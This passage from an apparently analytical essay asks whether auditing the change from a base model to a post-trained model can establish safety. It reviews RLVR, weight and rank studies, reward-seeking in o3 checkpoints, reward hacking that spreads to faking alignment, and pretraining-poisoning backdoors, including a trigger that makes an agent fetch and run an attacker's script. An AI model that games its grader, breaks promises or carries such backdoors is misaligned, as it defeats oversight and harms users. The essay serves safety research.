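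The best evidence that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) mostly selects among abilities the base model already has comes from a different experiment by Akgül and colleagues. Their method, ReasonMaxxer, uses no reinforcement learning and no help from a stronger model. It takes a few hundred of the base model's answers to some tens of problems and finds the tokens at which the model was uncertain. It then makes those tokens more likely if they led to correct answers and less likely if they led to wrong ones. After minutes of training on a single GPU, the models matched or beat models trained with full reinforcement learning. All the good solutions in the training set came from the base model, so that view looks fairly strong for these mathematics tests.

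Selection isn't necessarily harmless, though, since the same method might make common the frauds, threats and lies that a base model can also write.

### Reasoning models with many shifts

Not every reasoning model stays close to its base. In *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) applied a version of Lin's token comparison to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, counting the positions in its answers at which a smaller model would have chosen another token. An ordinary chat model's token choices differ less from its base's as an answer goes on, but the reasoning model's differences from two 1.5B models without reasoning training fell to about 20% of positions, then rose and stayed near 30%. Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability is less superficial than the ability to follow instructions.

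Model size complicates the comparison, since a 32B model's predictions would probably differ from a 1.5B model's even if neither had learned to reason. But size can't be the whole explanation, because a 1.5B model trained on similar reasoning data stayed close to the 32B model throughout.

The other complication is that the 32B model was trained by distillation, which means SFT on another model's answers (here DeepSeek-R1's), so Li and colleagues were not testing RLVR directly. Their result agrees with those of Huan and colleagues and the Qwen team, who also found that imitating another model's reasoning shifts tokens throughout an answer. Many developers train reasoning models this way, at least in part. Olmo 3 Think, for example, went through SFT before reinforcement learning, so an auditor who compared the finished model with its base would see the effects of both.

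Li and colleagues found most of the disagreement at the beginnings of sentences, where the reasoning model often wrote "wait", "perhaps" or "alternatively". These words look stylistic, but "wait" can also make the model go back and check its work. The rate of disagreement fell from about 40% at the first token of a sentence to about 15% a few tokens later. When the large model wrote only the first few tokens of some sentences and a small one finished them, the pair kept 86% to 100% of the large model's performance on four tests, with 30% to 50% less computation.

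Reinforcement learning itself can produce many token shifts if developers change what it rewards. In *Rebellious Student*, Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2026) had a model solve problems, then checked how the probabilities of the tokens in its correct answers changed when it first read a known solution. Some tokens became less likely. Kim and colleagues took these as signs that the model had found its own way to the result, and gave them extra credit in training.

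The comparison between the trained models and their bases used 30 problems that the base rarely solved. Ordinary reinforcement learning kept about 80% of the base's top candidates even at high-divergence positions. The new method kept only about half of the top 20 and had far more high-divergence positions. It was also more than ten times as likely to turn a token with a base probability below 0.1% into the first choice.

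The new method also raised accuracy more than ordinary reinforcement learning did. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 10.4% on AIME 2024, 19.8% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 27.9% after training with the new method. This gives developers a reason to adopt methods that shift more tokens, and an auditor can't assume that the shifts will be few just because a model was trained with RLVR.

### From single tokens to whole answers

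Since a few tokens can matter so much, an auditor might limit the total divergence instead of counting shifted tokens. The mathematics of such a limit is well understood and shows how small the divergence would have to be.

For a given prompt, let *P* be the base model's probability distribution over complete answers and *P*′ the trained model's. Each model's probability for an answer is the product of its next-token probabilities. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the KL divergence between whole answers is also a sum:

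KL(*P*′ ‖ *P*) = Σₜ E[KL(*p*′ₜ ‖ *p*ₜ)].

Here *p*′ₜ and *p*ₜ are the two models' predictions for token *t*, and E is the average over the prefixes that the trained model writes. *Sparse but Critical* includes a proof. Small divergences therefore add up over an answer, and reasoning models write very long answers.

The auditor wants to know about outcomes, such as the answer containing usable instructions for a weapon. The total variation distance is the largest possible difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one outcome:

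TV(*P*′, *P*) = max |*P*′(*A*) − *P*(*A*)|,

where *A* can be any set of answers. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result that Kim and colleagues also use, connects it to the KL divergence:

TV(*P*′, *P*) ≤ √(KL(*P*′ ‖ *P*) / 2).

If the right-hand side is 0.01, training has changed the probability of every outcome by at most one percentage point, so the auditor would not need to list the bad outcomes in advance.

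Suppose an answer has 1,000 tokens and an average divergence of 0.01 nats per token (a nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithm is natural). The total is 10 nats, and the bound is √5, or about 2.2. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so a bound of 2.2 gives no information.

The reinforcement-learning copy that Huan and colleagues trained, the closest to its base, does little better. If their figures are per-token averages, as seems likely, the bound reaches 1 after about 24 tokens on MATH-500 and about 105 on IFEval.

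Even with a better inequality, the limit of 0.01 would not rule out a large increase in dangerous help. Suppose the base model begins its answer to some request with "Sure" 1% of the time, and gives dangerous help in exactly those cases. Training makes the model begin with "Sure" every time and changes nothing else, so the probability of dangerous help rises from 1% to 100%. The divergence is log 100, or 4.6 nats, all at the first token. Averaged over 1,000 tokens, that is 0.0046 nats per token, less than half the limit.

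To guarantee a change of at most one percentage point, the divergence over the whole answer must be at most 2 × 0.01² = 0.0002 nats. For 1,000 tokens, that is 0.0000002 nats per token, which is 50,000 times smaller than 0.01. Such a small divergence would be difficult to measure, and even a model compared with itself might exceed this limit because of the batching effect that Usama and Qadir found.

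The Qwen team derives a similar bound for the swapping experiments. If the trained model takes over wherever the KL divergence exceeds a threshold ε, the mixed answers differ from the trained model's by at most ε times the number of tokens the base model still writes. With ε at 0.01 and 900 such tokens, the bound is 9 nats, which is again too loose to guarantee anything. The team notes that the actual divergence at these positions is usually far below the threshold. Even so, the evidence that the mixed answers behave like the trained model's comes from measuring their accuracy in mathematics, which is only one of many outcomes.

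Suppose an auditor did know that post-training changed the probability of each bad outcome by at most one percentage point on every input, and also knew how often the base model produced those outcomes. If the base model gave dangerous help at most 0.5% of the time on any prompt, the trained model would do so at most 1.5% of the time. This would be a sound delta-only audit. The auditor would not have to test the released model for dangerous help, even to look for hidden triggers, because the bound would cover prompts that contained them.

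Both conditions are hard to meet. The bound must hold on every input, and an average over test prompts can't establish that. If a sleeper agent differs from its base model by 20 nats on one prompt in a billion, the difference adds only 0.00000002 nats to the average, a ten-thousandth of the limit. The base model may also be unsafe itself. The base version of Llama 2 7B gave maximally harmful answers to most of Chen and colleagues' harmful requests, so a guarantee that the released model was within one point of that rate would not show that it was safe.

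An increase of one percentage point is also large when the outcome is rare. If the base model misbehaves once in 10,000 answers, the bound would allow the trained model to misbehave about 100 times as often. Limiting the increase to one in 10,000 would require an average divergence of no more than 0.00000000002 nats per token.

The bound also limits the improvements that developers want. A model that satisfied it on every input could not have raised its chance of answering any problem correctly by more than one percentage point. SimpleRL raised accuracy on AIME 2024 by 17 points, so by the same inequality its answers must have diverged from the base model's by at least 0.06 nats on average, 300 times the limit. Successful reasoning training will therefore fail the test on the problems it was meant to help with. An auditor could at most apply the test to other inputs, where training was supposed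 to change nothing, as Usama and Qadir's certificate does.

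## How much large-scale reinforcement learning reshapes a model

The evidence that reinforcement learning shifts few tokens comes mostly from open models with 32 billion weights or fewer, trained on mathematics alone. Frontier developers train larger models on many more kinds of task. Premise 2, that the change stays small under reasoning training, therefore depends on whether results from small runs hold for large ones.

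### The size of the runs

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe a typical academic run. They trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on 2,000 mathematics problems for 450 steps. With 128 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt, the model generated about 460,000 answers, or 230 per problem.

NVIDIA's *Mastering Agentic Techniques* reports that its open model Nemotron 3 Super made about 1.2 million attempts during reinforcement learning. That is less than three times as many as in the academic runs, but the tasks came from 37 datasets and 21 automatic checkers. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh describes the leading laboratories as betting on millions of tasks in thousands of environments, each of which is a set of tasks with the software that runs and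 scores them. So frontier training differs from the academic runs at least as much in variety as in length.

Frontier developers seldom disclose what share of their training computation goes to reinforcement learning, and a count of attempts is a poor substitute. By a common rule of thumb, a model with *N* weights needs about 2*N* arithmetic operations to generate a token and 6*N* to train on one. If the developer trains on every token the model generates, then

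RL compute / pretraining compute ≈ (8 × tokens generated) / (6 × tokens in pretraining).

If a reinforcement learning run makes 1.2 million attempts averaging 20,000 tokens each, its token count is about 0.5% of the 5.9 trillion used to pretrain Olmo 3 7B, which serves here only as a yardstick. If the attempts average 200,000 tokens, as they might on long software tasks, the ratio is about 5%. The share of chip time would be higher in both cases, because chips generate text less efficiently than they train on it. A percentage for a frontier model is therefore of little use without the token counts or computing time behind it.

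### Success within *k* attempts

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more often. An audit that draws out everything the base model can do also covers the released model's capabilities if RLVR adds no new ones, but misses some if it does.

One attempt per problem can't settle this, because a model may have an ability that it rarely uses. Yue and colleagues therefore gave the models many attempts and measured *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*,

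pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A model that solves a problem on 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

Nobody knows *p* exactly, so researchers sample *n* answers to each problem, where *n* is at least *k*, and count the correct ones, *c*. They then compute

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

and average the result over all problems. C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers out of *n*, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer. With four answers, one of them correct, three of the six possible pairs contain no correct answer, and pass@2 is 50%.

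Yue and colleagues found that, given hundreds of attempts at each problem, the base model solves some that the RLVR-trained model misses. If RLVR created new abilities, we would expect the reverse. The table shows the percentage of problems solved at each stage of the training run, on the practice problems and on new ones from the same collection.

| Training steps | Practice, 1 attempt | Practice, 256 attempts | New, 1 attempt | New, 256 attempts |
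|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The trained model did much better with one attempt per problem and slightly worse with 256. On the new problems, most of the improvement came in the first 150 training steps, and after that the model mainly got better at the problems it was trained on. In a similar comparison on the AIME 2024 competition, a trained model solved 19 of the 30 problems, while its base model solved those 19 and four others.

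The trained model's answers vary less, which explains part of the gap. Yue and colleagues made its sampling more random, so that its answers varied as much as the base model's, but this narrowed the gap only slightly. They also found that distillation from a stronger model raised success at every number of attempts. Their claim is therefore specific to reinforcement learning, and a developer who also uses distillation can't rely on it.

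The subset pattern also had an exception. Of the 51 coding problems with listed results, the trained model solved 20 and its starting model solved 23, but the trained model solved one that the starting model did not.

Averages can hide such exceptions. If a model forgets ten answers and learns ten others, its score stays the same. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared nearly 30 pairs of models question by question. Applying supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning to base models produced moderate to large gains in mathematics and logic, with low to moderate forgetting overall.

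#### Lucky guesses and missing signals

Some of the base models' successes may be luck. A program that guessed AIME answers at random, from 0 to 999, would have a 64% chance of solving a given problem in the 1,024 attempts that Yue and colleagues allowed. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) agrees with researchers who suspect that base models are guessing, and cites a trained model that kept its lead on a coding test even when many attempts were allowed.

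Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection. They removed the AIME problems that were easy to guess, then read the reasoning behind the base model's rare correct answers to the hardest remaining problems. Leaving out one unclear case, they found at least one valid solution for five of six problems. They also found the same overall pattern in coding, where guessing rarely works because a program has to pass a set of tests. Their reply is reasonable, but six problems are very few, and the coding results are now mixed.

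A separate argument explains why short runs might fail to add abilities even if reinforcement learning can. In GRPO, a widely used method, the training signal for an answer is

*A* = (*r* − mean reward) / (standard deviation of rewards),

where *r* is the answer's reward and the averages are over the group of answers to the same problem. If all eight answers fail, they all have the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes this point about standard RLVR: the problems that most need new reasoning are the ones that provide no signal.

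How much this matters depends on the length of the run. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has about a 21% chance of solving it at least once in 230 attempts, the number per problem in Yue's run. In a run 50 times as long, it would almost certainly succeed several times, and training could build on those successes. Yue and colleagues leave open whether larger-scale training would overtake the base model.

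### Longer training and combined skills

*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a Qwen model with 4 billion weights on a family of symbolic programming puzzles. The model had almost no success for a long time, then improved abruptly. The same thing happened on a simulation of bouncing balls, and on another set of puzzles with a 14-billion-weight model from a different family. *RL Grokking Recipe* presents this as evidence that reinforcement learning can discover new procedures. The Qwen model had already been through post-training, so the result doesn't directly compare a base model with a trained one. But it does show that a short training run can end just before the most important change, and that an auditor who stops sampling checkpoints too early can miss it.

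Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether a model can gain new abilities by combining old ones. They taught a model to predict the output of individual functions that transform strings of text, then used reinforcement learning to train it on combinations, in which one function's output becomes the next one's input. The model could then solve combinations it had not seen, including chains longer than any in training. The skill also carried over to a different task, as long as the model already knew that task's basic operations. Training on the same data by next-token prediction produced none of these gains.

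*Select and Improve* (2026) found a more limited effect on problems that chain together several calculations in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. When the earlier fine-tuning included some two-part chains, reinforcement learning greatly improved performance on chains of three to five parts. Without those examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, although the model could do each part separately. *OMEGA* (2025) found an even weaker effect. After practising two mathematical skills separately, often to more than 69% accuracy, models almost always failed when a problem required both.

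Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a game in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 3 × 5 + 7 = 22. They classified each solution by the shape of its expression, meaning which operations feed into which. After reinforcement learning, the model could handle more numbers and shapes it had not seen in training, though some lopsided shapes remained difficult. They argue that pass@*k* alone would not have revealed this pattern.

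Reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills, but not reliably, and what the model practised beforehand seems to matter a great deal. Selection and new ability are also harder to separate than the dispute suggests. Suppose a task has five steps and the base model makes the right choice at each step 10% of the time. It completes the task once in 100,000 attempts, so 256 attempts would reveal the ability only about 0.3% of the time. If training raises each choice to 90%, the model succeeds on 59% of its attempts. Training has only selected among choices the base model already made, but in practice the released model can do something its base could not. That difference matters more to an auditor of dangerous capabilities than whether the base model technically had the ability.

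### Two fixed tokens

The strongest recent evidence for selection comes from an experiment that used no training. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) fixed the first two tokens of a base model's answer and let it write the rest. When the answer began with a full stop and a blank line, followed by "Okay", Olmo 3 7B's accuracy on the MATH-500 test rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the version trained by reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-14B, the opening "Alright," raised accuracy from 72% to 87%, about the same as its trained counterpart.

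Wang and colleagues found these openings, or cues, without using any correct answers. They listed 20 openings that the base model was fairly likely to write. For each opening, they sampled 16 answers to each of 30 problems, then chose the opening that led to the most agreement among answers. Olmo's answers got longer with its cue, but length did not fully explain the improvement, because other openings produced much longer answers and lower scores.

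Reinforcement learning had made the same openings more likely, raising the probability of Olmo's cue from 14% to 65% and of Qwen's from 4% to 58%. The trained and base models diverged most within the first two tokens. When the base version of Olmo continued from an opening that the trained version had written, it was about as accurate as the trained version.

The cue worked because of associations in the training data rather than its meaning. In Olmo's midtraining data, 83% of the synthetic examples of worked-out reasoning began with "Okay". Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token version of that data and retrained the model. Accuracy with "Chicken" as the cue rose from 2.4% to 37.2%, almost the same as with "Okay".

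These experiments are strong evidence that reinforcement learning mostly selected existing abilities in these two models. But Wang and colleagues studied reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model, and they caution that pipelines with several stages may add capabilities that no cue brings out. They found no effective cue for Llama 3.1 8B. The effect may also be unusually strong in models like Olmo, whose data repeatedly paired similar openings with reasoning.

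The punctuation of the opening also affected safety, which matters to an auditor. On 200 unsafe requests, Olmo's base model gave harmful responses 0.2% of the time after the reasoning cue, but 42.4% of the time after "Okay" with a comma instead of the full stop and blank line. Reinforcement learning on mathematics happened to favour the safer opening. If it had favoured the other one, training with no dangerous content could have made the model much more dangerous.

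### Sparse changes and dominant directions

Some developers publish a model's weights from before and after reinforcement learning, so researchers can check larger runs by comparing the two sets. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*. They found that reinforcement learning, which they define to include preference methods such as DPO, left 68.5% to 96% of the weights effectively unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

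Their most useful case for the question of scale is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained directly from its V3 base model for more than 8,000 steps, about 18 times as many as in Yue's run. Even so, 86% of the weights did not change, which is good evidence that sparse changes are not just a product of short training on small models. But V3 has 671 billion weights, so the 14% that did change comes to about 94 billion, more than the total in most of the models that researchers have examined token by token.

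Some of the sparsity comes from rounding. Mukherjee and colleagues count a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001, but all the models they compared store weights in bfloat16, a format that keeps only two or three significant digits. A stored weight near 0.01 can change only in steps of about 0.00006, so smaller adjustments are lost when the developer saves the model.

Rounding doesn't explain all of the sparsity in the weight updates. Mukherjee and colleagues retrained the model from the starting checkpoint, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The result was nearly identical to the original trained model and scored slightly better. They attribute the sparsity mainly to training on text close to what the model would already write. Fine-tuning a model on its own filtered answers also gave sparse updates, which supports the suspicion that the source of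 the text matters more than the choice between imitation and reinforcement learning.

#### One direction out of thousands

A change that touches few weights can still be complicated. The usual measure of complexity for a matrix is its rank. Any matrix of weight changes can be written as a sum of simple pieces,

Δ*W* = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …,

where each *u* and *v* is a list of numbers giving a direction, and each σ gives the strength of that piece, from strongest to weakest. The rank is the number of pieces with a strength above zero. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the updates had more than 99% of the highest possible rank.

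Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, kept only the strongest piece of each matrix's reinforcement learning update and added it to the base model. The resulting model reached on average 99.17% of the fully trained model's accuracy on reasoning tests. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, this replaces nearly 17 million numbers with about 8,200. Supervised fine-tuning and distillation did not show the same pattern.

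The two results are compatible because rank counts weak and strong components equally. An update with one component of strength 10 and thousands of strength 0.001 has full rank but only one dominant direction.

The 99% figure is a ratio of the two models' accuracies, not of their gains over the base model, so it overstates how much of the gain was recovered. If a base model scored 72% and the trained model 87%, a model with 99.17% of the trained model's accuracy would score 86.3%, which is 95% of the gain. Cai and colleagues also enlarged the strongest piece of the update until it was as long as the whole update, so they tested an amplified version of part of the change. Still, their result agrees with a further experiment by Akgül and colleagues, who trained small adapters to copy the predictions of four reasoning models. The adapters had less than 0.5% as many weights as the base models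 and needed only 100 problems, yet they matched the reasoning models' accuracy on two mathematics tests.

#### Why low rank doesn't mean low consequence

A single piece of an update can have a large effect because of how a model uses its weights. When the activations *h* pass through the changed matrix, the strongest piece adds

σ₁(*v*₁ · *h*)*u*₁

to the output. In other words, it measures how strongly one pattern, *v*₁, is present in the activations and adds a matching amount of another pattern, *u*₁. If *v*₁ responds to harmful requests and *u*₁ points away from refusal, then this one piece could stop the model from refusing. If *v*₁ responds to a secret trigger, it could create a sleeper agent. Du and colleagues' refusal direction, which made a chat model refuse every harmless request they tried, shows how much one direction can control.

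The tests of low-rank updates also measured only reasoning. A low-rank update that keeps 99% of a model's accuracy in mathematics may leave out any changes that made the model more sycophantic or more willing to cheat. If so, an auditor who studied only the dominant direction would examine the change the developer intended but miss the changes that most need an audit.

### Learning to please the grader

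The dispute over capabilities leaves out what a model tends to do with them. During reinforcement learning, a model may learn to do its tasks well, or to work out what its grader (the program or model that scores its answers) rewards and provide that. As long as the grader rewards what the developer intended, both kinds of model behave the same way, so comparing their answers on ordinary tasks would not distinguish them.

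In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell them apart. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy read that the grader rewards completing tasks, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other read the opposite. The documents described only what each party wanted, never how AI models behave, so they gave the copies no behavior to imitate. Højmark and colleagues then gave both copies coding tasks that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

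They applied this method to checkpoints from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capabilities, without safety training. At an early checkpoint, the copy that believed the grader rewarded task completion broke its promise 40% of the time, compared with 24% for the other copy. At a late checkpoint the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap had grown from 16 percentage points to 78.

They also used harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Here they measured the gap as

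logit(*R*₁) − logit(*R*₂), where logit(*p*) = log[*p* / (1 − *p*)].

*R*₁ is how often the model uses a style when the grader supposedly prefers it and the other party doesn't, and *R*₂ is how often it does so when their preferences are reversed. Comparing the log-odds of these rates keeps the measure sensitive when a model already uses a style nearly always or nearly never. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour grew during training. The corresponding gap changed little when the documents described a conflict between users and OpenAI's leadership, or between users and EU law, with no grader involved.

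To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership, and the method identified each model's target on short programming tasks. The results apply to coding and to a run without safety training, so they don't show how often the released o3 would break a promise. The invented documents may also have had side effects. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking well below its usual rate, perhaps because they made the model think more about honesty. But such a side effect wouldn't easily explain why the difference between the two copies grew so much.

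The experiment also shows that a low-rank change can have a large effect. Højmark and colleagues used rank-32 adapters to give the copies their new beliefs, and at the late checkpoint those beliefs determined whether the model usually kept its promise or usually broke it.

#### Why such traits spread

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies a related idea from evolutionary biology, the Price equation. In its usual form, the change in a trait's average level is

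Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄* + E[*w* Δ*z*] / *w̄*,

where *z* is the level of the trait in an answer, *w* is how strongly training reinforces that answer, and *w̄* is the average of *w*. The covariance measures selection: a trait becomes more common if the answers that have it earn more reward. The other part covers changes in the trait itself from one round to the next.

For example, suppose half of a model's answers include reasoning about its grader, and these answers succeed 60% of the time while the rest succeed 40%. If training reinforces answers in proportion to their success, 60% of answers in the next round will include such reasoning. A trait can spread this way without anyone deliberately rewarding it, as long as it is more common in answers that succeed than in answers that fail.

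*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* tested the equation on features inside a model being trained on grade-school mathematics. Whether a feature initially occurred with correct or incorrect answers was associated with the direction in which it changed, though the size and course of the change varied.

Results from small runs seem least likely to carry over when it comes to reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* presents a toy model in which more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to win out, even if it starts out rare. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a trick that works in only one environment raises success there by 10 percentage points, while thinking about the grader raises success everywhere by 2. In a run with only that environment, the trick has the advantage. In a run with 1,000 environments, the trick adds an average of 0.01 points, while thinking about the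 grader still adds 2. A run on mathematics alone could therefore produce a model that doesn't think about its grader, even if frontier training with the same method produces one that thinks about almost nothing else. This is mostly theory so far, but the o3 checkpoints show the trend it predicts.

#### From cheating to other misbehaviour

Reward hacking means getting a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the task, such as by making a test pass without fixing the program. Anthropic's 2025 study of reward hacking in production training, by MacDiarmid and colleagues, found that it can lead to other kinds of misbehaviour. arngrimr, in *When 'Successful' Safety Evaluations Become the Trap*, quotes Anthropic's account that every measure of misalignment rose sharply when the model learned to cheat, though nobody had trained it to misbehave in those other ways. When researchers asked about its goals,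 the model reasoned about how to appear aligned.

A later Anthropic study found more limited effects. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how Richard Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude in August 2026 on the worst training environments they could find. This "Hacker Opus" cheated often, but on requests unrelated to hacking or grading it was no worse than the ordinary model, and it refused, for example, to help with a terrorist plot. But when researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader clearly visible, they could get it to do things it otherwise refused.

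The difference between the two studies affects how an auditor should test. If cheating made a model behave worse in general, almost any broad set of safety tests could detect the change. But a model like Hacker Opus would pass those tests unless some of them looked like graded tasks. A reward-seeking model could be even harder to catch, because if it recognises a safety test and predicts that the grader will reward good behaviour, it will behave well throughout the test.

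Reinforcement learning can also improve a model's tendencies. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model partly on realistic situations that called for traits such as truthfulness and fairness. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training*, these situations made up only a small share of the reinforcement-learning data, but the model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, including tests of deception and sycophancy. Harmful fine-tuning also did less damage to the trained traits. This is further evidence against premise 3, that a small change has small consequences.

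### What outsiders cannot measure

Højmark and colleagues could follow reward-seeking through the o3 training run because they worked with OpenAI and had its internal checkpoints. Frontier developers do not publish their base models, so an independent auditor of a closed model can't repeat that work. The auditor can test the released model and compare it with earlier releases, but can't find out how many weights changed, how the base model would have ranked each token, or which problems it could have solved in 256 attempts.

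DeepSeek published both R1-Zero and its base, so Mukherjee and colleagues could include a run of that size. But R1-Zero's post-training consisted only of reinforcement learning, and findings about it may not apply to a closed model that went through several kinds of post-training in many more environments. Even with a public base checkpoint, auditors could not tell which stage of post-training had made a model more willing to break promises. They would need checkpoints from between the stages, which only the developer has.

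## What the finished model inherits from its base

An auditor with every checkpoint since pretraining could trace all the later changes and still not know whether the base model was sound. Premise 4 addresses this by assuming that somebody has already vetted the base. But under the superficial alignment hypothesis, a model gets its capabilities from pretraining, so it may get serious flaws there too. Pretraining text comes mostly from the web, and there is far too much of it for anyone to read.

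### Poison that survives later training

Anyone can publish text that ends up in a pretraining corpus. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested whether an attacker could use such text to control a finished chatbot. They pretrained models with 600 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poison, then applied SFT and DPO with ordinary data. An attacker could plausibly reach that share, since Zhang and colleagues estimate that well-timed edits to Wikipedia alone could poison nearly 0.3% of the pretraining data for an early Olmo model.

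Researchers tested four attacks that poison a model's pretraining data. Three planted a backdoor, in which a trigger made the model write gibberish, repeat a private prompt or comply with harmful requests. The fourth needed no trigger and taught the model biased or false comparisons, such as that California is larger than Texas. All the attacks survived post-training except the one that made the model comply with harmful requests. The gibberish attack worked on up to 100% of prompts, and it persisted even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned. Without the trigger, the poisoned models' answers looked no different from those of clean models.

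Post-training can remove some poison. In the harmful-requests attack, safety training seems to have overwritten the backdoor, although Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models were too weak to learn it properly. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) describes a poisoned model with 6.9 billion weights in which fine-tuning on simulated alignment data cut the attack's success to nearly zero. But if the number of poisoned samples an attacker needs hardly grows with the corpus, as the paper reports, training on more data doesn't dilute the threat.

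Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, extended the test to agents, models whose output a computer runs as commands. They pretrained three Qwen3 models on 100 billion tokens, again with 0.1% poison, and turned each into an agent through SFT, DPO and RLVR on clean data. The poison linked a trigger to a command that downloads a script from the attacker's website and runs it. The attacker could rewrite that script at any time without changing the model.

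One trigger was a rare string of symbols, which the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could occur naturally on Anthropic's computers. The table shows the percentage of triggered prompts for which the finished agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts.

| Model size | File-path trigger | Rare-string trigger |
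|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 4.0 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 10.5 |

These figures count a success in any of 32 attempts, so they overstate the risk of a single attempt. An 8% success rate per attempt would be enough to produce the 92.7%. But an agent may encounter the same trigger thousands of times, and the attacker needs to succeed only once.

Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning. The poisoned agents produced the malicious command in 0.0% of samples on a standard set of command-line tasks. On general benchmarks, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter base models averaged 58.5%, compared with 58.3% for the clean one.

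The attack's success rate depended heavily on the form of the poisoned documents. Some were fake transcripts in which an agent obeyed the trigger. Others stated the rule in ordinary prose, for instance in a programmer's note about a routine repair. For the largest model and the file-path trigger, the prose led to the 92.7% success rate and the transcripts to only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that the prose taught the model something like a fact, which clean post-training never contradicted. This fits the superficial alignment hypothesis rather well, since the model learned the dangerous rule in pretraining and later learned a way to act on it.

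Comparing checkpoints would mislead an auditor, because the backdoor would appear to come from SFT. The base models rarely produced the command because they hadn't yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests. After SFT taught them the format, the largest model's success rate with the file-path trigger was 92.0%, and it stayed close to that after DPO (91.3%) and reinforcement learning (92.7%). The auditor could read every SFT example without finding the backdoor's source.

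These experiments use models of at most 4 billion weights, plant only a fixed command and leave out midtraining, which might weaken or strengthen the poison. At the lowest dose, 2,500 documents in the whole corpus, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of prompts, and that figure comes from a single training run. The success rate rose with model size in every configuration, but three small models are a weak basis for predicting the result in a very large one.

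### Text about AI and later behaviour

A model can also pick up bad tendencies without an attacker. The web contains a lot of writing about AI systems that deceive people, seize power or resist being switched off. *Alignment Pretraining* tested whether such text affects how a model behaves when it acts as an AI assistant.

The researchers pretrained versions of a model with 6.9 billion weights, changing only the text about AI. For one version, they filtered out most of that text. For two others, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well in difficult situations. They then gave each base model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned but tempting, for instance because it would let the AI avoid a shutdown. The table shows how often each version chose the misaligned action.

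| Text about AI in the training data | Scenarios covered by the added documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples had much more effect than adding bad ones, and the benefit extended to scenarios that none of the added documents covered. The benefit also lasted through post-training. After identical SFT and DPO, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text. An auditor who examined only the post-training data could not have predicted that difference, because both models had the same post-training data.

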